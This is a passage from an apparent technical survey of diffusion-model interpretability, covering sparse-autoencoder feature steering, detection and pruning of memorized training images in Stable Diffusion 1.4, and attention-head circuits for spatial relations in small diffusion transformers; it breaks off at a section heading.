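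A feature's name may fit the images that activate it even if steering with the feature has little effect or causes an unrelated change.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) examined feature naming and steering in FLUX.1 [schnell]. They trained most of their SAEs on single-step images of 256 × 256 pixels, mainly using the full residual stream after layer 18, whereas Surkov and colleagues had used only that layer's update.

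At first, more than 99% of the features never became active, even though the SAEs explained over 60% of the variance. A few dozen directions in the residual stream contained most of the variance. If one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a 10% error in the first adds 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the second adds only 1. Training therefore does little to make the SAE learn features for the second direction.

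Shabalin and colleagues solved this by rotating the activations onto their principal components and rescaling each component to the same variance before training, which left fewer than 30% of the features unused.

They compared these SAEs with another kind of dictionary, inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). ITDA has no trained encoder. It goes through a set of activations, and whenever the current dictionary reconstructs one poorly, it adds that activation to the dictionary. A search procedure then finds a few entries that together approximate each new activation. ITDA takes minutes to build and generally reconstructed activations better than an SAE of similar size.

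Shabalin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to score interpretability. Gemini wrote a description of each feature from images with the feature's active regions marked in blue, then judged whether individual images fit the description. SAE and ITDA features had similar distributions of accuracy, and both generally scored higher than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. The scores are given as histograms without averages. When the researchers inspected the features, ITDA entries more often represented colors and textures, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, but the automatic scores did not reflect this difference.

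Steering worked only when the prompt was already related to the feature. Adding an anime feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but had no effect on prompts such as "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Steering was limited to the first five of seven steps because steering all seven left visible artifacts. The evidence consists of examples, so it does not show how often a readable feature fails to control the image.

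### Unused features in D-Scope

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested steering more systematically in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on two one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs cover five layers of each model, five ways of preparing the input or initializing the SAE, and three ways of enforcing sparsity: the TopK and ReLU versions described earlier, and JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

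An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still leave most of its features unused. On layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, one TopK SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active in the latest 256,000 training tokens. Xu and colleagues checked 184 of its features, and only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

Initializing the SAE's bias at the average activation increased the number of features used in every comparison. In layer 14 of SANA-Sprint, it raised the share of features used by a ReLU-based SAE from 19.9% to 85.7%, while explained variance rose only from 93.9% to 94.6%. SAEs trained on later layers also tended to use more of their features, even though they reconstructed activations less accurately.

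### Choosing a feature from a description

Xu and colleagues then tried to find a feature for an edit such as "red dress" without a written label for each feature or an example of the edited image:

1. The model generates 10,000 images, and the program finds the 64 in which a feature is most active.
2. It cuts out a small patch around the most active position in each image. SigLIP 2, a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors, converts the patches to vectors.
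3. The program averages these vectors, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. The result, $v_i$, represents feature $i$.
4. It compares $v_i$ with the text vector of the requested edit and selects the most similar feature.

Direct selection uses the vector for "red dress", which may favor a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive selection therefore subtracts the vector for "dress":

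$$r=\frac{t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})}{\lVert t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\rVert},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\, r\cdot v_i .$$

The program adds the decoder direction of the selected feature $i^*$ at layer 14, only where the dress appears in the original image. The prompt and starting noise stay the same.

The benchmark has 100 edits in ten contexts each, or 1,000 cases. The edits cover colors, materials, patterns, local appearance and states such as an open umbrella. The original prompt does not specify the attribute in half of the cases and specifies a conflicting one in the other half. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the requested description.

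For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a dense direction by generating one image from the original prompt and another from a prompt with the desired change. They averaged the activations over the region in each image and took the difference. Unlike the feature selection, this method uses an example of the desired image. The table shows the scores multiplied by 1,000. SANA, the multi-step model that SANA-Sprint derives from, uses the same dictionaries.

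| Generator | Dense direction | Direct selection, average of 15 SAEs | Contrastive selection, average of 15 SAEs | Contrastive selection, best SAE | Best SAE's share of the dense gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 78% |
| SANA | 34.8 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 86% |

Contrastive selection had the higher average gain in all 45 comparisons, but it did not consistently reduce changes to the rest of the picture. With the best SAE for SANA-Sprint, the LPIPS outside the edited region was 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the dense direction. Colors and patterns were easier to change than states or shapes.

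The number of usable features explains some of the variation in steering. The three SAEs with the fewest usable features were the worst at steering in every setting. Among the other 12, however, those with more usable features tended to do worse in Nitro-1-PixArt, so having many readable features to choose from is not enough for good steering.

### Why choosing the best strength flatters the result

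For every case and starting noise, Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths, kept the image with the highest SigLIP 2 score, and reported that score as the result. This raises the average score even if the steering direction is useless.

If a useless direction changed the score randomly, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 on the table's scale, the best of ten independent attempts would still average about 15. The real bias is probably smaller, because images made at neighboring strengths resemble each other. But the weakest setting changes the image very little, so the best change in score will rarely be far below zero. A positive average gain for every SAE is therefore unsurprising, and the benchmark table has no random direction for comparison.

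The best strength for the dense direction was chosen from the same options, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias from the percentages. If the true gains were 10 for the SAE and 20 for the dense direction, the SAE would achieve 50% of the dense gain. If choosing the best strength added 10 to both, it would appear to achieve 67%. The headline figure of 86% also comes from the best of 15 dictionaries. The 15 averaged 79%, 69% and 82% for the three generators.

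The test uses SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the strength and score the result, so any peculiarity in how it scores images could make the feature look more effective than it is. A user could achieve these results by generating ten versions and keeping the best, but the test does not show how well the feature would work on other images, with the strength fixed in advance and a different model scoring the results.

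### Detecting and removing a concept

A single feature can be a very good detector. Xu and colleagues used 77 images that people had labeled for nudity to choose one SANA-Sprint feature, then tested it on 118 new images, including difficult cases such as swimwear. A random image with nudity activated the feature more than a random image without nudity 98% of the time. The experiment did not test whether suppressing the feature would stop the model from generating nudity.

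They did test removing painting styles, using a feature-selection rule adapted from SAeUron, a 2025 method by Cywiński and Deja for removing concepts from diffusion models. SAeUron trains one SAE across all denoising steps. The adapted rule ranks features much as RIEBench does, by comparing each one's share of total SAE activity for the target style with its share for other styles, and selects the top feature.

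Wherever the selected feature's activation $z$ exceeds a threshold $\kappa$, the program replaces it with

$$z' = -\bar z\, z ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's average activation in images with the target style. The threshold is the average over all ten styles in the test. If a feature averages 2 for Van Gogh and 0 for the other nine styles, the threshold is 0.2. An activation of 3 then becomes −6, while an activation of 0.1 stays the same. This pushes the image away from the style, which is a stronger intervention than setting the feature to zero.

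Xu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the styles and tested each style with eight kinds of object and five starting noises. As a control, they applied the rule for a different style. For each generator, the table first lists the SAE that removed styles best among those that kept other styles and objects at least 90% recognizable, then a more aggressive one.

| Generator and SAE | Target style not recognized | Other styles recognized | Objects recognized | Target style not recognized in control |
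|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK | 53.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, ReLU | 89.0% | 52.6% | 57.8% | 49.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU with centering | 44.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU with standardized inputs | 86.0% | 50.8% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The two conservative SAEs had specific effects, since the control failure rates matched the classifiers' error rates on unedited images. But they left about half of the target styles recognizable. The aggressive SAEs removed more, largely by damaging images in general. Even a feature for the wrong style made the target unrecognizable about half the time. Xu and colleagues chose the conservative SAEs using the same images they report results on, so these scores may be somewhat optimistic.

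Results for single styles varied even more. With the conservative SAE for SANA-Sprint, the classifier no longer recognized Van Gogh, Mosaic or Pencil Drawing in any edited image, but it failed to recognize Neon Lines in only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, the rule worked for Neon Lines in 90% of images and for Red Blue Ink in none. Some images in which the classifier no longer recognized the style still had visible brushwork or mosaic patterns. All of these features had ranked first for their style, so a high rank is not enough to predict whether a feature can remove its style.

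## Memorized training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. Researchers have studied what happens inside the model when it does this, and whether removing a few neurons or weights stops it from reproducing the image. This test of removal is more definite than one for a painting style, because there is a single picture to look for.

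### What counts as a copy

In verbatim memorization, the model reliably produces an almost pixel-perfect copy of a training image. In template memorization, it copies only part of the image, such as the background or an object, and varies the rest.

Most studies use the same 500 prompts, which are captions from LAION, the model's training data. Ryan Webster identified them in 2023 with a tool for extracting training images. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) sorted them into verbatim and template cases. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used only 300 because not all 500 reliably lead to copying.

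Researchers measure copying with SSCD, a network that recognizes copied pictures. It converts each image to a vector, and the SSCD score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated image and the training image. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) treats a score above 0.7 as a copy. It generates ten images from different starting noises and counts the training image as still memorized if at least one of the ten is a copy. An average score can miss a copy, since nine scores of 0.2 and one of 0.8 average only 0.26.

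SSCD compares whole images, so it often misses partial copies. Before any intervention, Hintersdorf and colleagues measured a median SSCD score of 0.83 for verbatim prompts but only 0.04 for template prompts. The SSCD scores and copying rates below are therefore for verbatim copies unless stated otherwise.

### Why a model copies some images

The training loss favors copying. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the function with the lowest loss on a finite set of images can only reproduce those images. Real models don't reach this minimum. The paper also proves that a network must grow with the number of training images to represent this function, while a smaller network can represent the noise estimate for the underlying distribution.

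This doesn't explain why one model copies some images and not others. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) proposes that copying depends on how many training images lie close together. A model with the lowest possible loss represents the data as a sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each training image. Where many bumps overlap, the model can generate images between them. It can generate little from an isolated bump except the training image at the center.

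Suppose there are $P$ training images, and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability that a random image falls within a fixed distance of a point $x$. The expected number of training images near $x$ is then $P\,p_{\text{in}}$. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is one in a million, a set of 10,000 images has an expected 0.01 neighbors there, and a set of 100 million has 100. For images with $N$ numbers, Merger and Goldt write $P = e^{\alpha N}$ and $p_{\text{in}} \approx e^{\nu N}$, so that

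$$P\,p_{\text{in}} \approx e^{(\alpha+\nu)N} .$$

As $N$ grows, this number goes to zero if $\nu < -\alpha$, where the theory predicts copying, and to infinity if $\nu > -\alpha$, where it predicts new images.

The tests used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and faces from CelebA. Models trained on few images copied the isolated ones most. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where images were close together and last where they were sparse. Models also copied more from classes with more varied images.

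The theory assumes that training images are independent samples, so it doesn't directly cover duplicates, a known cause of copying in Stable Diffusion. But Merger and Goldt suggest that a prompt narrows the set of relevant training images, which makes each one more isolated. If a caption always accompanied the same photograph during training, that photograph may be the only relevant one. They did not test this in Stable Diffusion.

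### A large difference between two noise estimates

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that the two noise estimates used in classifier-free guidance differ unusually strongly for memorized prompts. Their score is the average size of the difference over $T$ denoising steps:

$$D = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr\rVert_2 .$$

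An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, and the starting noise helps determine which one the model generates. A memorized prompt leads to nearly the same picture from almost any starting noise, so it changes the noise estimate more than an ordinary prompt does. This difference is often visible after a single denoising step.

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this score on memorized prompts and 500 ordinary ones. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a random memorized prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the AUROC was 0.966 after one step and 0.996 over 50 steps.

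The score is less reliable for partial copies, because it also includes the regions that the model did not copy. Chen and colleagues classified individual images instead of prompts, since a memorized prompt can produce a new picture from some starting noises. After one step, the AUROC was 0.979 for full copies and 0.918 for partial ones. When they set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary images, the score over 50 steps detected every full copy but only 56% of partial copies.

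### Attention to trigger tokens

Ren and colleagues looked for signs of copying in cross-attention. With ordinary prompts, the start token receives more than 80% of the attention on average at every step, even though its vector is the same for every prompt. With memorized prompts, much of this attention moves to what they call trigger tokens, which are a few words or the end token and its copies.

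They measure the change with entropy, as Xiao and Legrady did, but calculate it over the prompt's tokens instead of image positions. The entropy rises when attention moves from the start token to trigger tokens, because the attention is then spread more evenly. Suppose that for an ordinary prompt, 90% of the attention goes to the start token and 1% to each of ten others. The entropy is 0.56. If, for a memorized prompt, 20% goes to the start token and 40% to each of two trigger tokens, the entropy is 1.05.

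Attention entropy is higher for memorized prompts mainly in the late steps. At the first step, it is lower on average, perhaps because ordinary prompts require the model to collect information from more words. The entropy in individual layers can still be used to tell memorized from ordinary prompts at that step, especially in the fourth of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers.

Which tokens trigger copying also depends on the kind of copying. When the model reproduces the training image paired with a unique caption, more attention goes to the end token and its copies, which contain information from the whole caption. When many captions share a sentence pattern, the model seems to respond to the words they have in common.

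To test whether copying depends on the trigger tokens, Ren and colleagues removed tokens from cross-attention, starting with those that received the least attention. Memorized images hardly changed until more than 60% of the tokens were removed, while ordinary images changed much sooner. After more than 90% were removed, the memorized images changed rapidly. Ren and colleagues also masked the end token and its copies and strengthened attention to the start token. This reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3, so the shift in attention contributes to copying.

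### Outlining the copied region

At the last denoising step, the end token's attention map is normally dark except for thin edges or scattered points. Chen and colleagues found that when the model reproduces a training image, the map is bright over the copied region, which they call a "bright ending". In 9,600 images, the end token's attention was close to zero for ordinary images, higher for partial copies and highest for full copies. This suggests that the prompt as a whole still influences the copied region at a stage when other images need only fine detail.

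They used the map to weight the copied region more heavily in Wen and colleagues' score. Over 50 steps, this raised the detection rate for partial copies from 56% to 93%, with the false alarm rate still at 1%.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) finds memorized regions without attention maps. If the model has copied part of an image, the values there can hardly vary, so even a small change to them makes the image much less probable. The log-probability is therefore sharply curved in the directions of those changes. For a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the curvature is $1/\sigma^2$, so reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 raises the curvature from 1 to 100.

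High curvature alone doesn't prove copying, because a prompt that asks for a black background also leaves little room for variation. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature for an empty prompt:

$$\Delta h = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(-\nabla^2\log p(z_t\mid c)\bigr) - \mathrm{diag}\bigl(-\nabla^2\log p(z_t)\bigr).$$

The diagonal has one curvature value for each number in the latent. A second version keeps the prompt and subtracts the curvature of a less-trained model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 instead of 1.4.

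They checked the results against Webster's outlines of the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. The table shows the average IoU with these outlines. "All images" also includes full copies and images without any copying.

| Method | Version 1.4, partial copies | Version 1.4, all images | Version 2.1, partial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.649 |
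| Curvature without subtraction | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.649 |
| Bright ending | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.933 |
| Curvature difference, empty prompt | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.943 |
| Curvature difference, less-trained model | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.947 |

Without the subtraction, curvature is little better than marking the whole image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the curvature difference clearly outperforms the bright ending, which often marks regions that the model did not copy. In version 2.1, the two perform almost equally well on partial copies, but the bright ending has a higher IoU when the test also includes images without copying (0.956, compared with 0.866 for the empty-prompt version). About 85% of the memorized prompts for version 2.1 begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce visually simple floors, which may make the bright ending look more reliable than it is. Kim and Lee chose the best threshold for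 each method on the test images, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

Their work also offers an explanation of why the score of Wen and colleagues works. Near the end of denoising, the squared difference between the two noise estimates, after rescaling, approximates the curvature difference at each position. The empty-prompt estimate would then serve as a baseline that removes regularities common to many images. Replacing that estimate with one from Stable Diffusion 1.1 for the same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.997 for the original score. A score that measured only the prompt's strength should work poorly in this comparison, because both models receive the prompt.

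The next table compares how well the signs detect memorization. The two studies used different ordinary prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. Stable Diffusion 2 refers to version 2.0 in Ren and colleagues' study and version 2.1 in Kim and Lee's.

| Sign of copying | Tested by | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in noise estimates, 50 steps | Ren and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.983 |
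| Attention entropy, mainly in late steps | Ren and colleagues | Above 0.999 | 0.978 |
| Attention entropy in one layer, first step | Ren and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Bright ending | Kim and Lee | 0.886 | 0.945 |
| Curvature difference, empty prompt | Kim and Lee | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Several of these signs detect known memorized prompts almost perfectly, but they don't show which weights produce the copy.

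### NeMo's search for neurons

Hintersdorf and colleagues developed NeMo to find the neurons responsible for each copy. It searches the cross-attention value layers in the shrinking half and middle of the U-Net. In preliminary tests, blocking value layers in the enlarging half had barely affected copying. Each neuron in a value layer produces one entry of a value vector.

To check quickly whether copying continues, NeMo runs the first denoising step from several starting noises and subtracts each starting noise from the corresponding noise estimate. The differences are more alike for memorized prompts than for ordinary ones. NeMo scores the similarity of each pair with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and takes the highest score. Copying counts as stopped when this score falls below 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 LAION prompts.

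The search has two stages:

1. NeMo selects neurons with unusual activity. If a neuron has the activation $a$ for the memorized prompt, and its activations for ordinary prompts have the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its score is $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$. NeMo switches off all neurons with $|z|$ above 5. If copying continues, it lowers this limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.
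2. NeMo removes unnecessary neurons from the selection. It switches the selected neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. If copying doesn't return, those neurons stay on.

For example, a neuron with an average activation of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a current activation of 0.5 has a $z$ of 6, so NeMo selects it in the first round. Many selected neurons turn out to be unnecessary, and the second stage removes them. This reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

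The results seemed to show that memorization is local. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median SSCD score for verbatim prompts from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off a single neuron was enough to prevent memorized output for 28 verbatim prompts, and switching off five or fewer was enough for two thirds of them. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Template memorization was less localized, and about a third of those prompts involved 50 or more neurons.

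The neurons also seemed to have little other use. Switching off up to 750 of them did not noticeably reduce image quality on ordinary prompts. NeMo found no memorization neurons for most of the 500 ordinary prompts that Hintersdorf and colleagues tested.

They say that these neurons trigger the copy and that other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional layers, carry it out. They do not claim that the neurons contain the whole image.

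### Pruning with Wanda

Chavhan and colleagues (2024) also argued that memorization is local, using a method called Wanda, which other researchers had developed for making language models smaller. As Kowalczuk and colleagues describe it, Wanda removes individual weights from the second linear layer of the MLP in each transformer block. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input:

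$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert x_j\rVert .$$

The method scores each weight by multiplying it by its input strength, so a weight of 0.1 with an input strength of 20 scores 2 and ranks above a weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 2, which scores 1. It finds the weights linked to copying by comparing the scores for a memorized prompt with those for an empty prompt. It then sets the highest-ranked weights, usually the top 1%, to zero.

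After this pruning, the original prompts no longer produce copies. Wanda and NeMo achieve similar results by changing different kinds of layers, so it is doubtful that either method locates the only place where an image is stored.

### Copies that return after pruning

*Finding Dori*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether pruning had actually removed the memorized images. Its six authors included all five NeMo researchers. The researchers gave the pruned models altered text embeddings, which are numbers supplied directly to the U-Net in place of an encoded prompt. These numbers don't need to correspond to any words. The copying rate in the table is the share of training images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

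| Model and images | SSCD, original prompt | Copying rate, original prompt | SSCD, altered embedding | Copying rate, altered embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, memorized images | 0.90 | 0.98 | – | – |
| After NeMo, memorized images | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| After Wanda, memorized images | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Unpruned, non-memorized images | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Almost every image remained recoverable after pruning with NeMo, and nearly three quarters did after pruning with Wanda. Repeating NeMo on the altered embeddings still left images recoverable. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, prevented copying but severely damaged the model's ability to generate images.

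The non-memorized images are an important control because a flexible enough input could make the model generate almost any image. The text embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the latent has 16,384. With the limited search in the main experiment, the generated images came to resemble the non-memorized targets more closely but did not copy them. (The paper's table gives a copying rate of 0.00, while its text gives 0.02.) A much longer search reproduced all 100 non-memorized photographs that Kowalczuk and colleagues tried.

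An embedding that produces an image is therefore not enough to show that the model memorized the image. Memorized images differed from ordinary photographs in that they needed only a small fraction of the search, even after pruning. This is good evidence that the pruned models still contained much of the information needed to draw the memorized images.

### Three arguments against locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues make three further arguments that memorization isn't confined to a small part of the model.

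Their first argument is that preventing one caption from producing a memorized image leaves many other text inputs that still produce it. They altered 100 random text embeddings so that all of them produced the same memorized image. The altered embeddings were even farther apart than the random ones had been. Starting from 100 ordinary prompts gave a similar result.

They next compared the activations that these embeddings caused at the first denoising step, using the same starting noise each time. The activations for 100 embeddings that all produced the same image differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produced different memorized images. This is weak evidence in the case of the value layers, because a value layer multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix, so very different embeddings will usually give different activations there even when they produce the same image.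 Kowalczuk and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the rest of the U-Net, where it is more informative.

Finally, they checked whether the pruning methods select the same weights for different embeddings of one image. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but NeMo often selected nothing in several of the later layers, and two empty selections count as perfect agreement. For both methods, the overlap between prompts for different images was about as large as the overlap between embeddings for the same image.

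These results undermine the claim that NeMo or Wanda can identify the weights that store an image, but they don't rule out localized storage elsewhere. Both methods choose weights by their activity for a particular input, so they may find different routes to the same storage location. Kowalczuk and colleagues mainly analyzed weights in the layers that the two methods prune, and they acknowledge that convolutional or self-attention layers could still show signs of locality. Hintersdorf and colleagues had found that switching off neurons in convolutional layers did not prevent copying, but an image could still be stored across many of these neurons.

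The neurons NeMo selected matter for generating a particular image from its prompt. Only this part of NeMo's finding still holds; the comparison with random neurons supports it, and the later results don't contradict it. As with the layers that control a painting style, changing how the model responds to a name or caption doesn't necessarily remove what it has learned.

### Removing the images by fine-tuning

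Kowalczuk and colleagues then fine-tuned all the U-Net's weights. During training, they took altered embeddings that produced a memorized image and paired them with new pictures of similar content and style. They also included ordinary LAION images to preserve the model's general abilities.

After five passes through the training data, altered embeddings reproduced only 2% of the memorized images, and the FID for ordinary images improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Other fine-tuning methods left more of the memorized images recoverable. SISS, which removes individual training images, left 39% recoverable, while ESD and Concept Ablation, which remove general concepts, left 98% and 97%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves, also failed.

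Kowalczuk and colleagues see this as support for changing the whole model. The result shows that this can work, but not that every weight had to change. They tested the fine-tuned model with the same kind of search that had supplied the training examples, so a different kind might still recover some images. The copies did not readily return after further training on ordinary images, and the copying rate was then 3%.

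### Evidence from other models

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, it was still the only model in 2026 with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts, so comparable studies of other models were not yet possible. Developers of later models removed more duplicates from their training data, which reduces copying but may not eliminate it.

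Tests on Stable Diffusion 2 provide some confirmation. Hintersdorf and colleagues could not find any properly memorized prompts for it in 2024, but other groups have used a smaller set that Webster identified. Kowalczuk and colleagues got similar results in version 2.0 with a filtered selection from this set. Altered embeddings recovered all the images after pruning with NeMo and 53% after pruning with Wanda, compared with 6% after full fine-tuning. These tests cover a narrower range of images, and the model is closely related to version 1.4.

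*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports a pruning method that reduces copying in diffusion transformers while maintaining image quality. Given the results on Stable Diffusion, a lower copying rate alone is weak evidence that pruning has removed the memorized images. Researchers would also need to check whether other inputs can still make the model reproduce them.

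## How a small diffusion transformer places two objects

Pruning a neuron or a weight shows that it matters, but not how the parts of a model work together. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) traces, through several steps, how a prompt such as "red square above blue circle" leads a model to draw the square above the circle.

Large generators often place objects incorrectly relative to each other. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) reports accuracies of 63.0% to 64.5% for placing objects in front, behind, left or right as seen by the camera. Wang and colleagues tested PixArt-Sigma, a later PixArt model, on 30 pairs of objects, and only eight pairs gave more than trivial accuracy. Some objects also tend to appear on one side regardless of the prompt. To study how correct placement works,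 Wang and colleagues needed a model that usually succeeds, so they trained their own on a task simple enough for a program to check every picture.

### The task and the order of learning

Each of the 10,000 training pictures has 128 × 128 pixels and shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a gray background. The caption gives the position of one shape relative to the other as above, below, left, right or one of the four diagonals. The wording varies ("above", "higher than"), and captions sometimes leave out a color. Some pictures show overlapping shapes, with captions that use "in front of" or "behind", but the tests cover only the eight directions.

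The models follow PixArt's cross-attention design. The largest, DiT-B, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. DiT-mini has six layers with six heads each, DiT-micro has six layers with three heads each, and DiT-nano has three layers with three heads each. All of them divide the picture into an 8 × 8 grid of image tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of encoding the captions:

- T5 gives each token a vector that depends on the whole caption.
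- Random token embeddings give each token a fixed random vector, plus a code for its position in the caption. A word's vector contains nothing about the other words.
- The third version also omits the position code, so the model does not know the order of the words.

A program identifies the shapes and colors in each generated picture and checks their positions. The main measure is lenient. The first object counts as "above" the second if it is more than 8 pixels higher, even if it is off to one side. DiT-B scored 84% with random embeddings and 81% with T5. Most errors were in drawing the objects. When both had the right shape and color, their relation was correct almost 99% of the time.

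Without word order, accuracy fell to 21%. The model drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures, also gave them the right colors in 42%, and also placed them correctly in 21%. Each figure is about half the one before, as one would expect if the model guessed which color belonged to which shape and then which object came first.

During training, the models learned individual colors and shapes first. With T5, they learned to combine colors and shapes correctly almost immediately afterward, perhaps because T5's vector for "square" already includes information from "red". With random embeddings, attribute binding improved gradually, followed by spatial relations. Larger models generally learned faster. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), another controlled study, found that spatial relations were harder to generalize to new combinations than attributes or counting.

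### Reducing millions of attention maps to one score per head

To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues generated 49 pictures for each of 96 prompts, with 14 denoising steps and two guidance passes. In DiT-B, this produces about 19 million cross-attention maps. Their method, the attention synopsis, summarizes them as follows:

1. A program finds each shape in the finished picture and marks its location on the 8 × 8 grid.
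2. It sorts the caption's tokens into groups, such as shape words, color words and relation words.
3. For each head and step, it adds up the attention from one object's positions to one group of words.
4. It combines the scores over the pictures and takes their mean or maximum over the denoising steps.

If $A(i,j)$ is the attention from image position $i$ to token $j$, $m_i$ is the object's mask and $w_j$ is 1 for the chosen words and 0 for the rest, the score for one picture is

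$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} A(i,j)\,m_i\,w_j .$$

Suppose a square covers four positions with a mask value of 1/4 each, and these positions give 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 of their attention to "above". The score is their average, 0.7. Because the mask follows the square, the average remains useful even when the square's position changes between pictures. For each pairing of an object with a group of words, averaging reduces the 19 million maps to a table of 144 scores, one per head.

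### The circuit with random embeddings

In DiT-B with random embeddings, head L2H8 stood out for its attention from the first object's region to the relation words. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L2H8 is the ninth head in the third layer. Another head, L4H3, attended from an object's region to the word for its shape.

L2H8 can turn a word into a direction because PixArt adds a fixed position code to every image token. If $p$ is the code for a grid position and $e$ is the vector for a relation word, the attention score before the softmax is proportional to

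$$(pW_Q)\cdot(eW_K).$$

In an invented example, a head's query at position $(x,y)$ is $(x,y)$ itself, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1 and $y=-1$ at the top. If the key for "above" is $(0,-3)$, its score is $-3y$. This score forms a vertical gradient, falling from 3 in the top row to −3 in the bottom row and staying constant across each row.

If "left" has the key $(-3,0)$, its score falls from left to right instead. For "above and to the left of", the head can attend to both words, and their gradients combine into a diagonal one. If the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores add up to 20, the two relation words together receive 67% of the attention in the top left corner, 50% in the top right and bottom left, and less than 1% in the bottom right.

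The head's value and output matrices then add a vector to the image tokens. This vector tags the positions where the first object in the caption should appear. Two layers later, L4H3 matches the tagged positions to the word for that object's shape and adds information about the shape there. The model therefore sets the first object's position before its shape, which is either a square or a circle.

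In Wang and colleagues' ablation tests, removing L2H8 reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing L4H3 reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. (The 67% baseline is lower than the 84% in the overall evaluation.) The relation measure is lenient enough that two objects placed at random would pass about 30% of the time, averaged over the eight relations, so without L2H8 the model seems to have little ability left to place objects. The model still gets most shapes right without L4H3, so other heads must also supply shape information.

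To test the connection between the heads, they combined the vector that L2H8 adds with the position codes and gave the result to L4H3 in place of real image tokens. L4H3 then attended to "square" from the tagged positions. The pattern was weak without the tag. This shows that L2H8's output is enough to direct L4H3's attention, although the test used artificial inputs and did not produce a picture.

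Similar relation heads appeared in DiT-mini and DiT-micro. DiT-nano had none and placed the objects correctly in only 9% of pictures.

### The circuit with T5

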